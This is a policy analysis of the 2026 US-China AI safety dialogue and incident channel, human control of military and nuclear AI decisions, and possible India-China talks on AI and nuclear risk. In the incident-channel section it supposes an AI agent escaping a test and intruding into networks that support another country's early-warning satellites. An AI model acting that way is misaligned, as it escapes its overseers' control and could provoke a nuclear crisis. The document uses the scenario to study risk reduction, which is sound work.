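The two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former US officials thought the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities.

The first discussion took place on 20 September at a meeting about trade. Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, where US officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Lonergan. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end.

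Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents" in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

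According to the fact sheet, both sides had agreed to use this name. But the Chinese State Council's announcement called the same two things an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. This difference is probably harmless, because everyone knows which technology the two governments mean. It would matter more if they published different versions of a rule about nuclear weapons.

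The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. By mid-November, disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian article based on *South China Morning Post* reporting.

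Both governments had promised another exchange on AI by the end of November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session that month.

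Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent described the military agreement on television the next day. By 28 November, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

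| Step | What exists in writing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | A separate announcement by each government | A published agenda |
| Incident channel | A separate announcement by each government | A definition of an incident |
| Military crisis memorandum | A promise to sign one | A signed text, as of mid-November |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Press reports of what Bessent said | A text from either government |
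| Nuclear risk dialogue with Russia | The three presidents' statement of 19 November | Steps for managing the risks |

Bessent gave more than one version of the military agreement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first version would cover an AI system that picks a target for a small drone, but the second might not.

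A nuclear launch would count as major under any reasonable definition, so on that point the Shenzhen agreement adds little to the Lima statement of 2024. It could add more in conventional war, for example by requiring a human to be involved in a missile strike or cyberattack on the other country's nuclear launchers. But China would have to confirm that it agreed to this, and both governments would have to define "major" and "involved".

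### Taiwan

On 17 July 2024, China's Foreign Ministry said it had suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A similar sale had halted official nuclear talks in 2008. Beijing can use such talks as leverage because Washington has usually wanted them more.

Biden and Xi agreed on the Lima statement four months after the suspension, so the suspension did not end all cooperation on nuclear risk. China has also been willing to discuss AI in 2026 without a settlement over Taiwan. In late September a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to maintain exchanges through an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

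China may be treating AI talks differently from arms control talks because it has its own reasons for wanting them. But this separation also gives both governments a reason to keep nuclear command off the agenda. If the AI dialogue started to look like arms control, Beijing might suspend it after the next US arms sale to Taiwan.

### Unequal arsenals and secrecy

SIPRI estimated that at the start of 2025 the United States had about 3,700 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile and China had about 600. As in the older nuclear talks, China can argue that the weaker side needs secrecy to protect its ability to retaliate.

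AI strengthens this argument because if China explained what its warning software can recognise, it would also reveal what the software might miss. The United States would take a similar risk by doing the same, but it has more warheads and a larger submarine force to fall back on.

China's secrecy also makes American restraint less likely. Perry World House notes that China's missile test over the Pacific in July 2026, which followed similar tests in the 1980s and in 2024, drew attention to continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its forces. American policy gives Chinese planners reasons to worry too. In August, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States would focus on limited nuclear options for managing escalation in a conventional war.

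The United States and China do not need equal arsenals to reach an agreement about AI. The Lima statement puts the same limit on both countries and requires neither to reveal its warheads or code. The gap between their arsenals is a bigger obstacle to a rule that requires inspection or covers warning software. That obstacle might shrink as China's arsenal grows, because a larger force needs less secrecy to survive, but so far China has not become noticeably more open as it has built more weapons.

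### Who is in charge?

The Treasury leads on AI for the United States, but it does not command nuclear forces or negotiate arms control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel, gave the main speech about the dialogue and announced the understanding on military AI.

In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles nuclear arms control, and its head led the Chinese delegation at the official talks in November 2023. A US Treasury official who wanted to discuss nuclear command would therefore have no obvious counterpart in a Chinese economic delegation.

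Economic officials started the AI dialogue on both sides, so the split is not simply between an American economic agency and a Chinese diplomatic one. In China, He Lifeng handles economic policy, and the Commerce Ministry announced the September discussion. The ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In both countries, other officials deal with nuclear weapons and military crises.

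This arrangement has advantages because Bessent and He already meet regularly and have access to their presidents. The 2024 Geneva talks included diplomats and technical experts but still went badly. The trade channel can probably produce a general agreement faster than an arms control delegation could, but other negotiators will have to write the part about missile warning.

AI could also become one more thing to bargain over. If the two countries discuss it in the same channel as tariffs, rare earths and farm exports, a dispute over any of those could delay work on a safety measure. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

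### Chips, models and the race to lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, though Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own.

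Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted an AI dialogue because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They also predicted tighter controls on China's AI development. Officials in Beijing who share this view could easily take an American request for information about Chinese AI as an attempt to slow it down.

Bessent insists that the rivalry does not affect the agreement on military AI. The Shenzhen meeting partly supports him, because it went ahead despite the new chip restrictions. During the Cold War, too, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and negotiated arms limits, even though the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades.

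AI is harder to separate from the rivalry than missiles were, because the same companies and models can serve commercial and military purposes. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If American officials use the incident channel to complain about those attacks, Chinese officials may see it mainly as a place for American accusations.

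The two countries also want different things from diplomacy on AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China is keener on international rules for AI but has resisted talks on limiting nuclear weapons. A full agreement on AI in nuclear command would require the United States to accept more rules for AI and China to discuss its nuclear forces more.

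Testing may be one of the easier subjects. Perry World House points out that many AI standards and testing practices come from companies and are already partly public. Governments could refer to them without disclosing classified programmes. Militaries would still need their own tests for missile warning, but the two sides could begin with the methods that are already public.

### After New START

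New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Three months later, the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years failed to agree on a final document, even though its chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

Neither event directly prevents an agreement between the United States and China, because New START never limited Chinese weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force. But without New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the United States can expand its forces in response to both Russia and China. Perry World House lists American concern about China's build-up among the main reasons efforts to extend the treaty failed. An American expansion would give China another reason to continue its build-up.

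These failures might also make AI a more attractive subject for talks. Perry World House argues that there may be more room for cooperation on AI in the nuclear domain than on other nuclear or AI questions. This is plausible for small steps, such as notifications, because they don't require a formula for comparing three arsenals. It is less convincing for restrictions on AI that finds mobile missiles or submarines, because each country would again worry about whether its weapons could survive.

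### What could the incident channel carry?

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent spoke of "serious incidents" in his November speech, which leaves most of these details unsettled. The channel may not have been operating by then, because a report from the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026), described it as something the United States hoped to build with China.

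The possible messages include the following:

- A military AI system has malfunctioned and might appear to be attacking.
- A company has lost control of an AI agent, which may have entered computers in the other country.
- Terrorists or criminals are using AI in a way that threatens both countries.
- A warning system has produced an alarm that its operators suspect is false, perhaps because someone has interfered with it.

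Of the notices the two governments might exchange, one reporting a fault in a warning system would be the most relevant to nuclear war and the hardest to send. The government sending it would be telling its rival that the system was unreliable at that moment.

China and the United States may also disagree about which AI risks are serious. Lonergan notes that China worries about AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. A Chinese official might want to report an American model that spreads banned political material. An American official would probably consider that free speech, and might take later reports from China less seriously.

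A useful trigger for a warning would describe what has happened and what the other side might wrongly conclude. For example, each government could agree to send a message when an AI system under its jurisdiction acts without authorisation and could reasonably appear to be attacking the other's nuclear forces, warning systems or military communications. This would exclude ordinary software faults and most commercial disputes, and neither government would have to prove the cause before sending a warning.

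Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters a network that supports Chinese early-warning satellites. The company must notice and tell the US government, which must work out whose network the agent has reached. An official must then get permission to admit the problem, send the message, and reach someone in Beijing who can pass it to the military. Chinese officers must then decide whether to believe it. A message sent within an hour could stop them from treating the intrusion as preparation for war, but a week of interagency meetings could make the channel worthless.

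The channel would help much less once a warning system reported incoming missiles and a president had only minutes to decide. An alert sent through economic officials would probably arrive too late, so a nuclear version would have to connect centres staffed around the clock.

### Would anyone answer?

Carla Freeman, a China specialist, doubts the value of the channel because Beijing refused a call in February 2023. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had asked to speak with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

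The equipment worked, so upgrading it would not have helped. A similar problem arose in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and US diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials. Many American analysts think Beijing dislikes crisis lines because they make it safer for US forces to operate close to China. Chinese officials may also hesitate to speak before the leadership has decided what to say.

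The balloon incident is an imperfect comparison for an AI accident. Austin called after the United States had shot the balloon down, and China had reasons to show anger by refusing the call. After an AI accident, the caller would often be the country at fault, and the other government would want to hear its explanation. Refusing to read a warning about a rogue AI agent would mostly hurt the country that refused.

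But the balloon incident raises a problem for this more hopeful view. China said the balloon had drifted off course by accident, but acknowledged owning it only after the Pentagon announced that it was tracking one. If that explanation was true, this was the kind of accident that an incident channel should handle, and China did not report it first. The United States has not shown that it would promptly report an embarrassing AI accident either.

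There is some evidence that communication has improved. The military crisis working group met for the fourth time in November 2026 and had an "in-depth exchange" on avoiding misunderstanding, according to the Chinese defence ministry (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). But these meetings took place while relations were fairly good, so they don't show whether the two sides would still use their channels during a crisis.

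Beijing might accept written messages more easily than phone calls. The original Washington-Moscow hotline was a teletype, which gave each government time to translate a message and consider its answer. Operators also exchanged regular test messages. An AI channel could work the same way, with each side automatically acknowledging receipt and sending a substantive reply later. This would not force China to cooperate, but it could let a leader receive useful information without having to appear friendly.

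### Lonergan's case and the Cold War record

Lonergan regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not change the balance of AI power and have no enforcement or verification, but they could still lower the risk of an accidental war. It is reasonable to judge the September agreement by whether it lowers that risk, and much fairer than judging it by whether it slows down AI.

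She looks to the Cold War for lessons but warns that the politics and technology are now different. The American and Soviet record shows that such measures can be useful even between enemies. During the 1967 Middle East war, Israel attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and US aircraft took off to help it. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flights for American entry into the war.

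A later agreement, from 1971, required the two countries to notify each other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. They also had to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if this could create a risk of nuclear war. Negotiators on AI could borrow this wording with few changes, because the duty to report depends on the danger, whatever technology caused it.

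In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for encounters at sea, including a ban on simulating attacks on each other's ships. Officers met every year to review incidents. The meetings probably helped the rules last, because people who knew the ships and the rules could deal with complaints without involving their leaders each time.

A 1998 maritime agreement between the American and Chinese militaries set up regular meetings, but it did not prevent the 2001 collision between their aircraft or provide a quick way to deal with it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. China and the United States have had no comparable AI crisis, so their leaders may see less need to prepare for one.

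AI is also harder to observe than a warship. Two captains can usually agree that their ships came too close, but the victim of a cyber intrusion may not know who or what caused it. The September agreement therefore needs more technical detail than the 1963 hotline did, but so far it has much less than the agreements of 1971 and 1972.

### What experts can change, and what they cannot

Unofficial talks could help most with the incident channel. Experts could define what counts as an incident, draft the first message and run exercises to learn which information the receiving side would believe. They could use fictional countries to avoid describing either government's real warning systems. The talks could also bring together AI experts and nuclear command experts, which the trade channel does not seem to do.

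Track 1.5 talks could also make some progress on secrecy. Experts are freer than officials to explore what China could explain without making its missiles easier to destroy. For example, describing how officers are trained to question an AI warning would reveal much less than disclosing the software's error rate against a particular decoy.

Mistrust over chips is harder to resolve. Experts can work out which testing methods are safe to share, but they cannot promise that Washington will not tighten export controls a week later. They also cannot resolve the dispute over arms sales to Taiwan, set the size of either arsenal or replace New START. They might persuade officials to keep a small channel for talks on AI open during a dispute over Taiwan, but Xi could still close it.

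Only the leaders can give the agencies clear responsibilities and order them to answer messages when relations are bad. The failure of February 2023 was a political choice, which years of experts rehearsing the call would not have changed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could publish the rule that Bessent described and order their militaries to join the AI dialogue without first resolving Taiwan or the chip dispute.

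## Could India and China hold such talks?

India and China could probably start unofficial talks on AI and nuclear weapons now. Official talks are much less likely, because China does not accept India as a nuclear-weapon state and does not want to appear to. Experts from the two countries have argued about each other's arsenals before, and their diplomats used to meet about disarmament, but there is no public record of an India-China dialogue devoted to AI and nuclear weapons. Relations are the best they have been since 2020, which helps. The hardest obstacles are probably Chinese indifference and India's other nuclear-armed neighbour, Pakistan.

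### Earlier contacts

In 2011 more than 40 military, academic and scientific experts from India and China talked directly about each other's weapons at a two-day event run by the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy. An Indian analyst said that China aimed nuclear weapons at about 60 Indian cities. A Chinese expert denied this and said that China had fewer than 100 nuclear weapons, none of them attached to a missile. The Indian side then put the number at about 400, according to the Carnegie Endowment. SIPRI's estimate at the time was about 240, so both figures were probably far off.

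Several Chinese participants were surprised that India distrusted China's nuclear intentions. One told the Indians not to believe reports of advanced Chinese weapons, because most of them were decoys meant to hide how backward China's defences were. This is unlikely to have reassured the Indians, and a similar claim about AI would be even harder to check.

A seminar in 2012 had one Indian speaker, Monika Chansoria of the Centre for Land Warfare Studies in New Delhi. According to the Carnegie Endowment, her proposals included hotlines, advance notice of missile tests and an agreement to report any accidental use of nuclear weapons. Neither government is known to have taken them up.

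The two foreign ministries also held an official dialogue on disarmament, non-proliferation and arms control. Accounts differ over whether it began in 2013 or in April 2015, when India Writes Network reported a "first consultation" in Beijing. Experts from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a Chinese think tank, joined the diplomats at that meeting. The agenda covered export controls and disarmament questions then before international bodies. At the sixth round, in 2019, the head of China's arms control department invited the Indians to Beijing for the next one, India TV reported.

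There is no public sign that a seventh round of the disarmament dialogue took place. In June 2020, Indian and Chinese troops fought in the Galwan Valley, and at least 24 soldiers died. In August 2026, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that institutional exchanges between the two countries were resuming, according to Global Times' *China, India hold 25th round of boundary talks* (2026). Neither government has announced that these exchanges include the disarmament dialogue.

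Public accounts of the official dialogue do not mention any discussion of Chinese or Indian weapons. Kulkarni (2022), in *Managing the China, India and Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma*, reports that regional experts believe the two countries have no official channel for nuclear issues. So the only known discussions of the two arsenals were unofficial. But the official rounds show that China's arms control diplomats are willing to meet India's, as long as the subject is nuclear weapons in general.

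### The recognition problem

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country is a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China first did so in 1964 and India in 1974. China also cites Security Council resolution 1172, which the Council passed in June 1998 after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons. In it, the Council told both countries to stop their weapons programmes and repeated that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Beijing worries that official nuclear talks would look like granting India this status.

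This is weak as a legal argument, because neither the treaty nor the resolution forbids a government from talking to India about its weapons. The United States did not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state either, and it voted for resolution 1172. In the same month, its deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, held the first of 14 meetings with the Indian envoy Jaswant Singh. Even some Chinese participants in the 2012 seminar thought that China had already acknowledged India's status in practice through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports.

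The political argument is stronger. China is the only Asian country the treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state. For *At a Crossroads?*, Dalton and Zhao (2020) interviewed a dozen Chinese academics, researchers and officers and found strong opposition to letting India join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The interviewees seemed more bothered by the standing membership would give India than by India's weapons. India cares about its standing too, and officially describes itself as a responsible nuclear-weapon state. The two governments could therefore have trouble agreeing on what to call a meeting.

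### Ways round it

Zhao (2016), in *The Time is Ripe for a China-India Nuclear Dialogue*, proposed starting with regular Track 2 meetings that both governments support. If these went well, officials could join later. If China disliked the phrase "nuclear dialogue", the organisers could call it a "strategic stability dialogue". Zhao argued that talks would let China clear up Indian misconceptions about its policy without giving India a new legal status, which only the treaty can grant.

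Beginning with experts is sensible. The new name would probably achieve less, since Indian newspapers would call the meetings nuclear talks regardless of their official name.

*Engagement without Recognition*, by the British think tank BASIC, borrows an idea from diplomacy with breakaway territories. The European Union has supported confidence-building projects with people in Abkhazia and South Ossetia while backing Georgia's claim to both. Similarly, China could discuss nuclear risks with India after making clear that its position on India's nuclear status had not changed. Both sides would agree in advance that the talks did not imply recognition. China would also have to treat India as an equal during the talks, because a government that feels slighted is unlikely to come back.

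India may dislike being compared to a breakaway territory or having to listen to a disclaimer about its status. But India and China have used a similar device before. Their 1993 border agreement refers to a "line of actual control" and says that these references do not affect either side's position on where the border should be. The agreement has let them manage a line they have never agreed on, although it did not prevent a serious clash in 2020.

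At the 2012 seminar, a Chinese participant suggested that the two countries promise not to use "weapons of mass destruction" against each other. Leaving out the word "nuclear" would avoid the question of status. This wording works for a promise not to use weapons, but not for a promise that humans will decide whether to use them. Both countries have renounced chemical and biological weapons, so it would sound very odd for them to say that humans would decide whether to use those.

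Focusing on AI may make the problem easier to avoid. China and India already discuss military AI at the UN, where their status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty rarely matters. Experts could begin with human control of military decisions in general and discuss nuclear command later. The Lima statement's sentence on "the decision to use nuclear weapons" also doesn't specify whose weapons, so China and India could each repeat it on the same day without signing anything with each other.

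### What the two countries share

Zhao thought in 2016 that no two nuclear-armed states had more similar nuclear policies than China and India. If both really keep their forces at low alert, neither much needs software that speeds up nuclear decisions. But Lora Saalman, who later wrote the SIPRI survey, had warned at the 2012 seminar against taking the similarities at face value.

| What they share | Where they differ |
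|---|---|
| Both pledge no first use | India says it may answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, and some Indians doubt that China's pledge covers disputed territory |
| Both have traditionally wanted small arsenals | India adjusts its minimum to the threats it faces, and China is building up quickly |
| Both have traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles | Submarines and ready-to-fire missiles in sealed canisters make this harder to continue |
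| Both say that humans decide on nuclear use | China said so jointly with the United States, and India by itself |
| Both abstained on resolution 80/23 | India has concerns as a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The doubt about disputed territory would be a good subject for early talks. Some Indian strategists suspect that China might use nuclear weapons against Indian troops on land that China claims, such as Arunachal Pradesh in India's north-east. The Chinese experts whom Dalton and Zhao interviewed called this a complete misperception, but China had not cleared it up with India. A Chinese participant could at least explain the pledge in an afternoon, without revealing anything about China's forces.

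The low alert levels may not last. Experts at Kulkarni's 2022 workshop wanted the region's first agreement to be a formal commitment to low alert. If China moves towards launching on warning, it will want faster warning software, and India may feel it has to follow. An agreement would be easier to reach before either country has bought the software and trained its officers to depend on it.

The shared abstention on resolution 80/23 is weaker evidence of common ground. Ballawar attributes India's abstention to a worry that the resolution did not reflect the security of nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, but China belongs to the treaty and benefits from the distinction that India dislikes.

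### India's position on military AI

India wants AI in its forces and prefers rules it helped to write. In March 2026 General Anil Chauhan, then the country's most senior officer, said that AI and autonomous systems would play a key role in future wars, according to India TV (2026). At the UN in October 2025, India presented a framework for "trustworthy" military AI with five principles: reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. These principles apply to software in general and don't specify how much of a nuclear warning system a machine may run.

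India has become clearer about the nuclear decision itself. Misri, the foreign ministry's most senior diplomat, also said in Geneva in February 2026 that nuclear weapons decisions would stay under human control, according to News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India’s commitment to responsible use* (2026). His statement backs the promise India made to the UN in November 2025. India still publishes nothing about AI in the systems that would inform the decision.

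India may have little to publish. An ORF commentary sees few signs that New Delhi will automate its nuclear command network in the short to medium term, because politicians keep tight control of nuclear weapons and India's military AI is at an early stage. But the commentary also argues that India should avoid a rigid doctrine while other countries adopt AI, and should upgrade the network to survive an attack. An Indian official who agrees might see talks with China as giving up options that India has not yet developed.

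India's research institutes also want to protect the country's freedom to choose. MP-IDSA (2025), a defence ministry think tank, described the challenge as safeguarding India's "strategic autonomy" while helping to set norms for autonomous weapons. It held two days of its seminar on military AI in what it called a Track 1.5 format, apparently meaning a mix of Indian officials and non-officials rather than talks with another country.

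In September 2026, the institute's head, Sujan Chinoy, argued for global norms at the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's main defence conference. He said they were urgent because AI was shortening the time for decisions and creating weaknesses, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026). His argument applies to nuclear decisions at least as much as to conventional ones. His remarks also show that an Indian with close links to the defence ministry can raise the subject in Beijing without much trouble.

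### A warmer year

Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Tianjin in August 2025, and relations have gradually improved. Xi went to New Delhi in September 2026 for a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies. It was his first visit to India since 2019 and the largest step so far in a cautious thaw, according to The Straits Times' *Modi and Xi express commitment to resolving border issue* (2026).

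The leaders do not seem to have discussed nuclear weapons. According to The Pioneer's *Modi, Xi put border peace and trade concerns at centre* (2026), they talked for 50 minutes, mostly about the border, trade and access to each other's markets. India's trade deficit with China was about $67 billion in the first half of the year, so AI in nuclear command has to compete for attention with subjects that matter much more to voters.

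Civilian AI has a better chance of reaching the leaders' agenda. At the BRICS summit, Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the group. But Hu Zhiyong, a Chinese specialist on India, warned that mistrust could keep cooperation from turning into real projects (Deng, 2026, *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op*). India often checks Chinese technology for security risks. Such concerns might affect talks about nuclear risk less, since neither side would have to buy or install anything.

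The border talks could be a useful route for experts' ideas. Wang Yi and India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, met for the 25th round in August 2026 and plan another in India in 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, India hold special representatives talks on boundary question in Beijing* (2026). Doval's post also makes him chair of the council that carries out India's nuclear orders. If experts produced a good proposal, he could raise it with China and also see that India's nuclear forces followed it. The US-China dialogue on AI, which economic officials lead, has nobody able to do both.

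### Submarines and second strikes

The best reason for talks is probably AI's effect on submarines. India has only a few submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and it relies on them to survive a first strike. China has far more resources to spend on finding them.

Some invented numbers show how quickly India's confidence could fall. Suppose that India keeps two of these submarines at sea, and that China has a 1 in 10 chance of tracking each one at any moment. If the two chances are independent, the chance that China is tracking both is

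0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

Suppose AI then gets better at picking submarines out of sonar and satellite data, and raises each chance to 1 in 2. The chance that China is tracking both becomes

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25%.

The true figure could be higher still, because the same sensors and software would be looking for both submarines. If they found one, they would be more likely to find the other.

India would not know these numbers, so it would have to plan for unfavorable ones. It could build more submarines and warheads, give crews more authority to fire, or use AI to speed up its own warnings. The last two would leave less room for human control, even if India kept its promise about who decides.

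Dalton and Zhao call the relationship between China and India "decoupled deterrence", in which China arms against the United States, India arms against China, and China takes little notice. Sensors that China builds to find American submarines could also find Indian ones, even if China gave no thought to India when building them.

Chinese experts have a similar fear. Those Dalton and Zhao interviewed were relaxed about most Indian weapons, but thought that unmanned vessels able to track missile submarines could make a crisis more dangerous. India is now developing underwater drones. Some Chinese strategists also worry that in a war India would send attack submarines into the South China Sea, where China's missile submarines are thought to operate. Both countries therefore have something to lose from better tracking, which is not true of many subjects they could discuss.

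Both countries have missiles and aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Reports suggest that Chinese strategists have considered striking Indian air bases early in a war. If an AI targeting system labelled a nuclear-armed launcher as conventional, a commander could approve an attack on it without knowing it was nuclear-armed. Experts could discuss how such systems should treat uncertain targets without revealing where any launcher is.

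### Why China might not bother

In an interview in the autumn of 2019, one Chinese expert told Dalton and Zhao that "India is not on the radar screen". Another expected China to stay at least ten years ahead in military technology. Some thought that India cared about nuclear weapons only for prestige, and that a dialogue about deterrence was therefore pointless.

This suggests that the recognition problem is partly an excuse. If Chinese officials wanted the talks, they could find acceptable wording, as they did for the border, but changing the title won't persuade them if they see nothing to discuss.

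The evidence is old, though, and comes from only a dozen people. They spoke before the Galwan clash, and before India tested a long-range missile with several warheads in 2024. One said that China ought to have a nuclear dialogue with India but that its foreign policy did not allow it. Many of them also agreed that unofficial talks about maritime issues and new technologies would be worthwhile, and AI fits the second of these topics.

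Some Indian experts expect China to become interested in talks once India's forces are more threatening. They may be right, but it would be a poor outcome if India had to enlarge its arsenal before China would discuss reducing nuclear risk.

Few Chinese experts know the subject, which would make the talks harder to organise. China's nuclear specialists mostly study the United States, and its South Asia specialists rarely study nuclear weapons. An organiser would have to bring the two groups together and also find someone who understands AI.

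### The border and the American connection

India says the whole relationship depends on peace at the border, which is still fragile. In October 2026 Indian media reported confrontations between patrols in Arunachal Pradesh. The state's chief minister played them down, saying that patrols from both countries sometimes cross because China does not accept the McMahon Line, which India treats as the border there (Sultan 2026, *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs ‘transgression, not intrusion’*).

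Senior commanders then negotiated for nearly ten days to calm the area before winter, with an Indian foreign ministry official present (Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026)). Days later, China called the border "generally stable" and repeated that it does not recognise Arunachal Pradesh as Indian (Outlook India's *China Says India Border 'Generally Stable'* (2026)).

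A worse clash could easily end a new dialogue on AI, just as American arms sales to Taiwan ended China's nuclear talks with Washington. But the confrontations in October led to more contact between the two armies. Unofficial talks would also be more likely to survive a clash than official ones.

India's ties with the United States are another source of suspicion. The Chinese experts in the 2019 interviews worried less about what India could build alone than about American help, especially with missile defence. Chinese participants might therefore assume that anything they told an Indian counterpart would reach Washington.

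This concern may have eased a little. StratNews Global's *India–China Thaw Tested by Borders, Trade And Trump* describes tension between New Delhi and Washington over tariffs, Pakistan and Russian energy. But it concludes that India can't solve its problems with the United States by siding with China, which remains India's main long-term challenge. India's better relations with Beijing look more like a hedge than a change of sides.

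### Pakistan

India has to deter two nuclear-armed neighbours with one arsenal. Kulkarni points out that a force large enough to be credible against China may no longer look "minimum" to Pakistan. In the Stimson Center interview *Rajesh Kumar* (2026), Kumar, a former head of India's Strategic Forces Command, discussed how to deter both without changing doctrine. So India is not completely silent on nuclear matters, though Kumar is retired and serving officers may not be willing to talk.

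Pakistan also gives India a stronger reason than China does to want fast warning. It has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and its missiles could reach Indian cities within minutes. It has set up an Army Rocket Force Command, which CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, sees as a shift towards fighting from a distance. If Pakistan fired conventional rockets in a crisis, Indian officers would have very little time to work out whether any of them was nuclear. India could therefore promise China that a human would make any nuclear decision, but would find it much harder to promise that AI would play no part in the warning.

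Indian participants would also worry that China might pass on what they said to Pakistan. StratNews Global reports an Indian assessment that China gave Pakistan advanced weapons, operational help and diplomatic support when India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. An Indian expert who explained how officers check a warning would have to assume that Pakistan's army might learn of it.

Zhao's 2016 proposal makes this worse from India's point of view. Zhao wanted China to stay in close contact with Pakistan during any talks with India and reassure it that China was protecting Pakistani interests. That makes sense for Beijing, which fears upsetting a close partner, but it would confirm what many Indians already suspect.

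### Would three be easier than two?

Some of the Chinese experts whom Dalton and Zhao interviewed suggested talks among China, India and Pakistan. Experts from all three countries took part in Kulkarni's workshop in February 2022, so the format is possible at the unofficial level. The workshop's proposals included an agreement on incidents at sea and discussions about whether all three could pledge no first use. China might be able to persuade Pakistan to take part when India could not.

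India and Pakistan have more nuclear agreements with each other than India has with China. In 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every year. Since 2005 they have had to notify each other before ballistic missile tests. These measures have lasted through very bad relations, and three-way talks could try to extend some of them to China.

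However, the format has serious problems. India does not see Pakistan as its peer and would resent a meeting that treated them as a pair. China does not accept either country as an equal on nuclear issues. Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons suggest that it might let field commanders decide on their use in a war, so a Pakistani officer might take "human control" to mean control by a colonel near the front, rather than by the prime minister as an Indian might assume.

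A three-way format would also leave out the United States, whose weapons influence China's the most. China is unlikely to limit its search for American submarines at the request of India and Pakistan. Occasional three-way workshops would be useful for comparing how each country understands human control, but India and China would still need to meet alone to discuss submarines or disputed territory.

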